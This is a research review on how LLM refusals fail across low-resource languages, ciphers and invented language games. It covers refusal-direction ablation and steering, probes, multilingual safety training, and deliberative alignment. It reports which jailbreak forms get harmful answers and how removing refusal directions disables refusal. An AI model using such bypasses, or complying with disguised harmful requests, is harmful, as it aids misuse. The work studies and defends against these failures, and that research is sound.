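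The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were prompts that the classifier had missed, while in Qwen, 68% were prompts that it had flagged but that the model answered even with the direction added. Amharic was the extreme case for Qwen, which originally refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its behavior gave no sign that it could tell them apart. Using Qwen's activations, the classifier still flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts. For more than half of all harmful Amharic prompts, the classifier flagged the prompt and the direction was added, but Qwen still did not refuse.

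*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the same conclusion for a different kind of model, a multilingual mixture-of-experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The study covered English and several Indian languages. A classifier could identify a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy from layer 1 but only 40% from layer 11, so the middle layers mostly discard information about the surface language. These layers also contain a harm signal that is shared across languages but stronger in English. A change in later layers produces the refusal, and its direction is almost unrelated to that of the harm signal. The model can therefore detect harm in every language but refuse more often in some languages than in others.

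### Four African languages

The strongest numbers on the other side come from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built a dataset called LoDNA, in which native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and then wrote culturally adapted versions. For each language, they took the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for safe ones, without scaling it to length 1, and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

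retained share = (*r*(English) · *r*(language)) / (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

A share of 100% means harmful and safe prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. Zero means they don't differ along that direction, and a negative share means harmful prompts look slightly safer than safe ones. The table gives the results for the literal translations at layer 16.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
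|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%, and the culturally adapted versions gave much the same picture.

This seems to contradict Aziz and colleagues, who found usable harm signals in Amharic and Swahili. Part of the difference comes from how the signal is measured. The retained share depends on the size of the gap between harmful and safe prompts, while AUC depends on the gap relative to how widely the scores spread, so AUC can be high even with a small gap if the scores within each group are close together.

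That isn't enough to reconcile the results, though. Suppose the English averages are five standard deviations apart, and scores are bell-shaped with the same spread in every language. A language that retains 10% of that gap would have averages half a standard deviation apart, which gives an AUC of only about 0.64. A negative share would give an AUC below 0.5.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies were designed. Oppong and colleagues took the direction from English alone, at one fixed layer, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer where removing the direction had the most effect. The layers were almost the same for Qwen (16 and 15), so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the gap for that model. The prompts also differed. LoDNA extends a set of questions that a model should not answer, with corrections by native speakers, whereas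 the 23-language study used Google's translations of prompts from other benchmarks. Running both measures on the same prompts would settle much of the disagreement.

Like Aziz and colleagues, Oppong and colleagues think roughly that the models encode the relevant concepts but fail to route them to refusal. One of their arguments is that, within each language, the directions for literal and culturally adapted harmful prompts were almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical. But they computed both directions by subtracting the same average for safe prompts, so the two would be nearly parallel even if both sets of harmful prompts merely differed from the safe set in the same way, for example in topic. Better evidence is an example in which Mistral gave a coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request, which it could hardly have done without understanding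 the request.

The study is also correlational, as Oppong and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not change the activations to see whether refusals followed. They also warn that the models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which probably distorts the activations before any safety mechanism acts.

### Is there one refusal direction for every language?

Researchers also disagree about whether a model uses the same refusal mechanism in every language. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages. Removing a direction computed from English sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

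If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues attribute it to models being worse at recognizing harmful prompts in those languages. Outside English, harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters, and the harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the two. In Llama 3.1 8B, the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for four other languages.

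However, the score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), even though Llama answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba prompts form a compact but poorly separated cluster. That may be right, but it means the score cannot explain much of the difference in refusals. They also point out that they analysed the layer where refusal happens, so their results concern a step after the model has identified harm.

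Yoruba was the only language in their set in which the models clearly failed to refuse harmful requests reliably. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but only cut it from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Ivanova (2026) tested whether other rare languages behave the same way in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after Ivanova removed a direction computed from each language.

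| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English direction worked everywhere, as Wang and colleagues would predict, and the Belarusian one worked nearly as well on most targets. The Bashkir direction did almost nothing to refusals in English. In Bashkir and Tajik the model was already complying with most requests, so Ivanova calculated how much of the remaining room each intervention used up:

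effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably changes refusals in any language tested, but this is too strong for Tajik. By the same formula, removing the Tajik direction has an effect of 0.30 on English and 0.63 on Belarusian, so the direction captures part of the shared mechanism.

These directions are weak partly because of the method used to find them. Wang and colleagues' procedure, which Ivanova replicated, discards harmful prompts that the model does not seem likely to refuse. In a language where the model refuses 8% or 12% of harmful requests, few examples remain, and their average may be too noisy to use. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding a refusal direction in a language where the model rarely refuses, whether or not the model recognises harm in that language.

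Ivanova's results on layers connect the dispute with Frank's. The Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at layer 30, where the refusal direction is usually strongest in this model, but resembled it more at layers 35 to 40. This would fit recognition that comes too late. In Tajik, though, the resemblance peaked earlier, at layers 20 to 25, so late recognition cannot be the general explanation. Ivanova tested only one model and checked the translations using knowledge of related languages, with the least confidence in Bashkir.

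Languages can therefore share a refusal mechanism even when refusal rates differ widely between them. Disabling a shared final step will stop refusals in any language where the model refuses, but this doesn't explain why the step fails to start in the others. When Ivanova added the English refusal direction to harmful prompts, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so the mechanism was partly available in all three.

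### What linear probes can and cannot show

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input and separates two classes with a straight boundary. It is unrelated to a probe by form, which changes the request. The harmfulness score with a cut-off is one example of a linear probe. If a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes them. The model may not use that information, so experiments that remove or add a direction in the activations are more informative than probes alone.

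Probes can also find patterns where there are none. Frank trained some on shuffled labels, and they could reach 100% accuracy. When Frank tested them on a category of prompts left out of training, their accuracy fell to chance, while probes trained on the real labels kept 91% to 100%. Accuracy on held-out categories of prompts is therefore the more useful measure.

A probe that passes this check may still have learned something other than harm. In the datasets that Wang, Ivanova and Aziz used, the harmful prompts come from attack benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so a high AUC in Khmer could mean that the model represents the meaning of the Khmer word for a weapon, not that it represents the request as harmful. Aziz and colleagues' classifiers did worst on requests about privacy, misleading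 information and overreliance on chatbots, where the wording is less direct. This would be expected if the classifiers relied partly on alarming words. Pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one on the same topic would be a fairer test.

Poor comprehension makes this worry more serious. Nawal and colleagues found that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Most of the evidence on activations comes from models of that size. When such a model seems to recognize a harmful request without refusing it, it may have picked up only the topic and missed the rest. The larger and closed models recovered 60.1% to 94.7%, so they are less likely to have this problem. It is unknown whether their harm signals also shift in rare languages, because outside researchers cannot examine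 the activations of closed models.

### Why refusal might miss what the model knows

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers a possible reason why a model might recognise harm but fail to act on it. The evidence comes mainly from OLMo-3 7B, whose developer has released versions from throughout its training. The activations that distinguish moral from neutral text had almost reached their final arrangement by the end of pretraining. But the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, so later training had built most of it.

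To see what refusals depend on, Reblitz-Richardson copied increasingly large portions of this moral information between matched requests. The model's moral judgments kept changing as the portion grew, but copying more than a single harm signal had no further effect on its refusals. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgments.

This fits mismatched generalization well, since an unfamiliar form could weaken the narrow cue for refusal without harming the model's broader understanding. But Reblitz-Richardson did not test ciphers or rare languages, and the causal result comes from 42 pairs of requests on one model. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are also a problem for the theory. Its refusals responded to moral content more broadly, which should make them harder to disrupt, yet in the 23-language study it refused only 32.5% of harmful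 requests in low-resource languages, almost as low as Qwen's rate.

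## Does safety training in one form carry over to others?

Safety training carries over well between many natural languages but poorly between language games, which are invented ways of scrambling text. In a 2026 study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful requests written in one language game. Its rate of unsafe responses fell to 8% or less in that game but was still 23% to 75% in others. In another study, training in English alone cut the rate in six other European languages from about 69% to 9%. Two newer methods train parts of the model that languages share, which further improves safety in languages such as Swahili. Neither has been tested on a cipher.

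These experiments are more direct than tests of finished chatbots, whose developers may already have trained them on the forms being tested. A researcher who trains a model on some forms and holds others back knows that the held-out forms were new, at least to that last round of training. The model should become safer on the held-out forms too if refusal depends on a request's meaning, but only on the trained forms if it depends on the form.

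### Training on language games

A language game is a rule for altering words, such as Pig Latin. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) used four traditional games and eight of their own, which insert, move or replace letters. They explained the rule in the prompt and had people judge the replies. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to between 44% and 97% of requests, depending on the game and the set of requests. These rates overstate the effect of form, because the prompt also urged the model not to refuse and told it to reply in the game.

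They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B on each of the eight invented games, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each training set had 300 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 810 harmless questions paired with ordinary answers to discourage the model from refusing everything in the game. The table's last column averages the seven models trained on a different game.

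| Game | Before training | After training on this game | After training on another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91–95% | 2% | 46% |
| 2 | 66–70% | 2% | 32% |
| 3 | 80% | 4% | 35% |
| 4 | 83–84% | 3% | 26% |
| 5 | 74–79% | 6% | 47% |
| 6 | 51% | 8% | 50% |
| 7 | 55–60% | 2% | 69% |
| 8 | 22–25% | 1% | 72% |

Long and colleagues conclude that the effects of training are largely confined to the game used. The high rates in the last column support this, but training on a different game still cut the unsafe-response rate by roughly 40% to 70% in the first five games. The rate didn't change in game 6 and rose in games 7 and 8. These comparisons are approximate, because the rates before training come from two sets of requests and the paper doesn't specify which set it used afterwards.

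Which other game the model had trained on also made little difference. For any held-out game, the seven results were within 12 percentage points of each other. The changes therefore probably come from something all the training runs shared, such as practice at reading altered text or at refusing, rather than from similarities between particular games. A model trained only on the 810 harmless questions would have helped separate these causes, but the study did not include one.

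A much smaller change gives the clearest evidence of shallow training. Game 1 inserts filler characters into words, and the researchers tested the model trained on this game with different filler but the same rule. Its unsafe-response rate was 2% with the original filler and 98%, 90%, 75% and 94% with four others. The rate for Game 1 was 91–95% before training, so the training gave little or no protection against three of the four variants.

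Training on more games did not solve the problem. A model trained on games 2 to 8 had rates of 2% to 7% on those games but 76% on game 1, which is worse than the 42% to 51% for models trained on only one of the other games. With one model and one held-out game, this result doesn't show that variety is harmful, but it is evidence that seven games are not enough for a model to learn the general rule.

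Even the low rates on trained games call for some caution, because Long and colleagues do not report how often the trained models refused harmless questions in the same game. The judges also counted irrelevant replies as safe, so a model that had become worse at following the game would have looked safer.

### Training on European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that answered most harmful requests because other developers had removed the refusal direction. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals over harmful answers.

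Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages, with 2,889 training requests and 1,400 test requests in each. English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese are high-resource. The researchers class Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, although all six have far more text online than Yoruba. The table gives the average rate of unsafe responses for each group.

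| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. For the 70B model, this fits Slovenian and Slovak, where the rates of harmful answers were 19.8% and 13.5% after English-only training, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. But English-only training still removed most of the harmful answers, even in these two languages. The 12-language mixture also contained 12 times as many examples, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of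 data.

The paper describes the 12-language mixture as the safest for both models, but the 8B results don't support this. The 8B model was safer in low-resource languages after English-only training, and leaving English out of the mixture gave the lowest average of all. With one training run per mixture, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

The smaller model may have done well partly because it often switched languages. After English-only training, it replied in the user's language only 47% of the time for low-resource languages, down from 84%. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language. A model that switches to English can reuse the refusals it learned in training instead of having to produce new ones in, for example, Slovenian. This would explain why the larger model seemed to generalize less well, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

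Safety training also transferred better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. In separate runs on the 8B model, the unsafe-response rate was 6.2% in Latvian after training in English, but 35.0% in English after training in Latvian. Transfer was better between closely related languages, with a rate of 1.9% in Portuguese after training in Spanish and 2.1% in Spanish after training in Portuguese.

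These results probably overstate how much a model can learn from a single language. Removing the refusal direction takes away a late step in refusing but may leave intact any ability the model already had to recognise harm in Polish or Czech. English training could then have reconnected that ability to refusal without teaching the model anything new about harm in those languages.

The training's effect on ability depends on the test. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many languages, no mixture lowered either model's average by more than about 0.3 points out of 100. An AI judge also scored the 70B model on short writing tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request. After training on all 12 languages, the model's fluency score in the low-resource group rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, but its correctness score fell from 4.2 to 3.3. The model may have been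 refusing harmless requests, since a refusal can be fluent and still fail the task, and every preferred reply in the training data was a refusal. The study did not count such refusals.

### Training at the layer where languages share meaning

Another remedy is to train the model to refuse based on what a request means. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds the layer where the language of a request least influences the model's activations, then trains the model, which the steering experiments described earlier did not do. The method has three steps.

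1. **Find the layer.** The researchers send the same questions in several languages and record the activations at each layer. They group the activations once by language and once by question, and calculate a silhouette score for each grouping. For a single activation, the score is

   *s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

   where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, the score is 0.75. The researchers average the scores and choose the layer where

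   *S*(grouped by question) − *S*(grouped by language)

   is largest. At that layer, a question about cutting down a stop sign is close to its Swahili translation and far from an English question about baking bread. In Llama 3.1 8B it is layer 14 of 32, and in the other models tested it is also near the middle.

2. **Train a classifier.** With the language model frozen, a small network learns to label activations from this layer as harmful or harmless. It produces a number *z*, which a standard function σ converts into a probability. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −[*y* log σ(*z*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*z*))], where *y* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

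3. **Train the model to use the result.** The model learns to answer a request *x* with the classifier's result available. The main version uses KTO, a training method that needs replies labelled as good or bad but does not need them in pairs. Training raises log[*P*(reply | *x*, *z*) / *P*₀(reply | *x*, *z*)] for good replies and lowers it for bad ones, where *P*₀ is the model before this step. A further term limits how far the model drifts.

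When the classifier detects harm, the system inserts, before the reply, a sentence stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model therefore doesn't have to act on a faint internal signal. The method depends mainly on the classifier's ability to detect harm carrying over to a new language.

Yang and colleagues trained on English, Chinese and Korean and tested on those three and seven others. The table gives unsafe-response rates on MultiJail, with ordinary KTO and ORPO (another training method that uses preferred and rejected replies) for comparison. Swahili and Bengali were not in the safety training.

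| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, all ten languages | Llama, Swahili | Llama, Bengali | Qwen2.5 7B, all ten languages | Qwen, Swahili | Qwen, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.0% | 46% | 39% | 12.5% | 56% | 27% |
| KTO | 3.4% | 19% | 9% | 7.8% | 57% | 11% |
| ORPO | 5.1% | 28% | 13% | 6.4% | 45% | 12% |
| LASA | 1.7% | 8% | 5% | 2.5% | 13% | 5% |

Ordinary training already carried over to most of the new languages. KTO brought Llama to 1% or less in Thai, Arabic, Italian, Javanese and Vietnamese, none of which were in the training data. LASA's advantage is almost entirely in Swahili and Bengali, and that advantage is less consistent on a translated version of HarmBench. Llama averaged 3.9% there with LASA and 4.3% with ORPO, and ORPO did slightly better in Bengali.

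The choice of layer seems to matter. When the researchers attached the classifier to Llama's final layer, the average rate over both sets of requests was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the chosen layer and 4.4% for ordinary KTO. This fits the finding that later layers are organised by language again as the model generates its reply.

LASA cannot make up for poor comprehension. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier detected harm in Swahili more accurately when the model scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili, though the gains were smaller once the model was fairly competent. LASA largely preserved scores on general tests of knowledge, conversation and mathematics, but those tests do not measure whether LASA made the models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

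The study includes one test outside natural language, in which emojis replace some or all of the words. Where the emojis closely matched the original words, the unsafe-response rate fell from 29% to 3% with both LASA and ORPO. Where the match was loose, it fell from 33% to 11% with LASA and to 4% with ORPO. LASA therefore did not have the advantage over ORPO that it had in Swahili. This is a limited test of a new form, because the printed example of a close match keeps much of its English wording. In the printed example of a loose match, the model misread a request about buying drugs as a discussion of risk.

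### Training the pathways that languages share

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, also look for something that languages share, but in the connections across layers. They first find neurons (individual units within a layer) that contribute strongly to refusals of harmful requests and less to ordinary replies. They then link two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one affects the other. This gives a set of safety pathways for each language, which they compare with the English set.

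To test whether the shared pathways matter, the researchers replaced the activity of the neurons in them with its average on harmless requests. In Qwen3 8B, the unsafe-response rate on one set of requests rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose less, from 31.4% to 52.7%.

They trained the models on harmful requests and refusals translated from English into other languages, updating only the parameters in the English safety pathways, which were less than 1% of each model's total. The average unsafe-response rate on MultiJail across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell from 34.9% to 4.6% in Llama and from 12.3% to 2.3% in Gemma 2 9B.

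Those languages were all in the training data, so a more relevant test leaves one out. Miao and colleagues did this with Gemma, leaving out Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali in turn. The average rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali still had the highest rate, at 7.3%, down from 13.0%. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives Gemma's original rate in Bengali as 20.3%.

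Training on English alone worked for Gemma, leaving an average of 3.9% on MultiJail. It didn't work for Qwen3, whose rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% when the other languages were included. The paper reports two different averages for the original Qwen3 model, 15.2% and 28.1%, so it isn't clear whether English-only training helped it.

Miao and colleagues also checked directly for over-refusal, which the other three studies did not. On XSTest, an English set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. On multilingual exam questions, no model refused more than 0.6%. Because XSTest is in English and exam questions rarely sound dangerous, these checks do not show whether a trained model would refuse a harmless but alarming question in Swahili.

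### Comparing the two remedies

Apart from training models to reason about safety rules or ethics, these studies offer two remedies. One is to add more forms to the safety data, and the other is to base refusals on something the forms have in common. The table compares how well each worked on forms left out of its safety training.

| Study and model | Safety training | Held-out forms | Unsafe-response rate on them | A new kind of form? |
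|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, Llama 70B | Seven language games | An eighth game | 91–95% → 76% | No, another game |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama 70B | English | Six low-resource European languages | 68.7% → 9.1% | No, other languages |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 8B | English, Chinese and Korean | Seven other languages | 21.0% → 2.3% | No, other languages |
| Yang and colleagues, emoji test | English, Chinese and Korean | Emojis | 29% → 3% (close match), 33% → 11% (loose match) | Partly |
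| Miao and colleagues, Gemma 9B | All the study's languages but one | The language left out | 10.1% → 3.9% | No, another language |

The rates come from different requests and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Nearly every test of transfer stayed within one kind of form. For example, a model that refuses in Swahili after training in English, Chinese and Korean has generalized to a new language, but this is little evidence that it would refuse requests written in a cipher.

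Adding more forms to safety training is simple and works well on the forms added. It may even be practical for languages, since their number is limited and machine translation is cheap, but there is no limit to the number of possible codes. Long and colleagues built a program in which a language model invents and revises games, taking under two minutes per game on average. For eight of the nine models tested, the program found a game that got harmful answers to at least 90% of requests. Not all of this success came from form, since the question was still in plain English in the printed example for Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, a developer who trains on each new game would have no reason to expect protection from the next one.

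Tying safety to meaning looks better suited to unfamiliar forms, but the evidence that it does more than ordinary training comes mostly from a few languages and models. The shared-pathways study compared its targeted method with LoRA, which used the same multilingual data but didn't target any pathways. On MultiJail, where lower is better, both methods scored 2.5% in Gemma, and LoRA came close in Llama, with 5.9% to the targeted method's 5.0%. In Qwen3 the targeted method did far better, with 8.3% to LoRA's 24.9%. For two of the three models, then, most of the benefit came from adding languages to the data. The two remedies also work together, since the targeted method needed those languages to do well on Qwen3.

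LASA may also have more trouble with ciphers than with languages. Models group translations together in their middle layers, probably because they were pretrained on a lot of text in each language. When the prompt has only just explained a cipher, the model has to work out the meaning of the text first. In Frank's experiments, the harm signal for enciphered requests appeared in Phi-4-mini only at layers 24 to 29. LASA reads Llama's activations at layer 14. If Llama decodes a cipher as late as Phi seems to, LASA's classifier will run before the meaning is available.

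That prediction could be wrong, because classifiers did detect harm in enciphered text once Llama 3.1 had been trained to decode it. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a model with LASA and another with ordinary training on the same data, then sending each copy harmful and harmless requests in the language games. Qwen2.5 32B would be suitable, because Yang and colleagues and Long and colleagues both worked with it, and it could read some of the invented games well enough to give harmful answers to more than 80% of requests.

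## Do capability and reasoning close the gap or widen it?

Greater capability tends to widen the gap between what a model can read and what it has learned to refuse. Reasoning can narrow that gap if developers also train the model to reason about safety. In a 2025 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, training of this kind cut the average rate of harmful answers on four types of jailbreak from 61% to 16%. Reasoning training that leaves safety out can widen the gap. Some models trained to reason about mathematics or code answered most of the harmful requests they were given in plain English. Nearly all of this evidence comes from requests in readable text, so it is much less clear how far reasoning helps with ciphers and rare languages.

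### The case that stronger models are more exposed

Wei and colleagues' argument about scale implies that the gap could widen as models grow. If a larger model learns to read more ciphers, languages and formats but its safety training stays the same, that training could fail in more of them.

Later work on unfamiliar codes supports the prediction. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) found that more capable models were more vulnerable to harmful requests written in codes taught in the prompt. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models better at decoding novel ciphers were also more vulnerable to attacks that used them. These attacks had success rates of 60% to 72% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

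The gpt-oss result is striking because the model reasons before it answers, and because a gpt-oss model gave harmful answers to less than 1% of translated requests in the eight-model language test. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the difference is large enough to show that good results in natural languages don't guarantee good results in ciphers. Handa and colleagues also point out that developers cannot include most user-invented ciphers in safety training in advance.

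However, the overall rate of harmful answers depends partly on how many requests the model understands, so a link between decoding ability and harmful answers doesn't show that safety training generalizes worse in stronger models. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three models. Its last column is the product of the other two.

| Model | Requests understood | Harmful answers among those | Harmful answers overall |
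|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Medium | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Strong | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The medium model gives five times as many harmful answers as the weak one, although its refusals carry over to the cipher much better. The pattern was similar in CipherChat, where GPT-4 gave more harmful answers than GPT-3.5 in some ciphers but did no worse once unreadable replies were excluded. The case that capability widens the gap is therefore strong for the overall risk of misuse (last column) but weaker for how well safety training generalizes (third column).

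The table also shows that the overall rate does not have to keep rising with capability. Once a model can read nearly everything in a given cipher, becoming more capable cannot help it understand many more requests, and any improvement in its refusals lowers the overall rate. Whether refusals improve depends on how developers train the model.

### Teaching a model the rules and how to apply them

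OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that capability can be used to close the gap. It attributes many safety failures to earlier training in which models had to answer instantly, even in difficult cases, and had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples because they weren't taught the rules directly. For o1 and its other o-series models, OpenAI instead taught the models the text of the rules and trained them to reason about it in writing, in a "chain of thought", before answering.

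1. **Train for helpfulness.** OpenAI first trains a reasoning model without any safety data.
2. **Generate examples.** It gives a model a set of prompts together with the safety rules that apply to each. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples.
3. **Remove the rules and fine-tune.** OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. The model has to produce the same reasoning without having the rules in front of it, so it learns both their content and how to use them.
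4. **Reinforce good reasoning.** In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model that can consult the rules scores the answers.

People don't have to write or label answers at any step. The approach suits unfamiliar forms because the rules are mostly about what the user asks for, such as help with breaking the law, rather than how the user writes it. A model that can decode a request and apply the rules doesn't need to have seen that encoding in its safety training. The same decoding ability that made GPT-4 more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 then also allows the model to refuse.

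OpenAI's published example uses ROT13. The encoded request asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, so that the police cannot find the owner. The prompt tells the model to answer in plain text and not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request letter by letter and writes it out in English. It then consults the policy and notes that running such a site might be legal, but that the user wants to evade the police, which counts under the policy as a request for help with wrongdoing. It also concludes that the user chose the encoding to get around the policy, and refuses in one sentence.

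This is how safety training should work if it follows meaning. Because the model replies in ordinary English, the encoding cannot have hidden the usual opening of a refusal, which complicates the Base64 results from 2023. But this is a single example that OpenAI chose, in one of the best-known ciphers, so it shows only that o1 can refuse in this way, not how often it does or whether it would in a code it had just learned.

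OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused harmless requests less often than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In its announcement, OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety scenarios outside the training distribution, but gives no separate figures for encodings or languages. In the o1 system card, it calls the o1 models its most robust to date and says their ability to reason opens new ways to improve safety. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways.

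*Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), an outside evaluation of o1, also found it safer overall but still vulnerable, especially to requests in mathematical encoding. The same weakness has persisted in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection: OpenAI's tests used jailbreaks designed to work on models without this training. New attacks could target the chain of thought itself. This is a serious problem for claims about security, but it matters less for tests of form, because a standard encoding such as Base64 was not designed to defeat any particular model.

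Results from later models don't show whether capability and reasoning close the gap or widen it. In OpenAI's 2025 exchange with Anthropic, encodings caused failures both in o3, which reasons at length, and in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't. Reasoning may have helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 resist Franco's fixed transformations, but Franco's figures don't distinguish the effect of reasoning from the effect of training on familiar encodings.

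### Refusals with and without reasoning

A fairer comparison is to train the same model in two ways. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this with the 8B and 70B base versions of Llama 3.1, using 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. They trained one version of each model to answer harmful requests with a short refusal and the other to reason before refusing.

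The researchers gave GPT-4o a set of guidelines and had it write the reasoning. They kept only responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then removed the guidelines before training, much as OpenAI did with its rules. The table gives the unsafe-response rates.

| Test | 8B, short refusals | 70B, short refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
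| Jailbreak prompts shared online | 45.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| CipherChat prompt with no cipher | 58.0% | 94.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 40.0% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 38.0% |

The largest fall, from 94.5% to zero, was on SelfCipher, which despite its name is CipherChat's role-play prompt without any encoding. This is therefore good evidence that reasoning helps a model resist misleading instructions, but not evidence about ciphers. The past-tense test comes closest to a change of form, and the improvement there was substantial but incomplete.

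In the two columns for short refusals, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model on two of the disguised tests and better on the other two, so size had no consistent effect. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers updated all of the 8B model's parameters but used LoRA for the 70B model.

Wang and colleagues argue that short refusals teach a superficial shortcut. A model can learn to match obviously harmful wording with an apology without using the rest of what it knows about harm. They express this with a standard bound from the theory of learning across different kinds of data:

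*ε*(test) ≤ *ε*(training) + *d*(training, test) + *λ*

Here *ε* is the unsafe-response rate, *d* is the distance between the model's representations of the training and test requests, and *λ* is error that no training could remove. Refusal training made the first term on the right very small, but may have left *d* large. In plots of activations from layer 22, disguised harmful requests overlapped with harmless ones after refusal training. After reasoning training, nearly all the disguised requests were separate from the harmless ones and closer to ordinary harmful ones. The plots fit the explanation but don't give a value for *d*. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large *d* allows a high failure rate but doesn't guarantee one.

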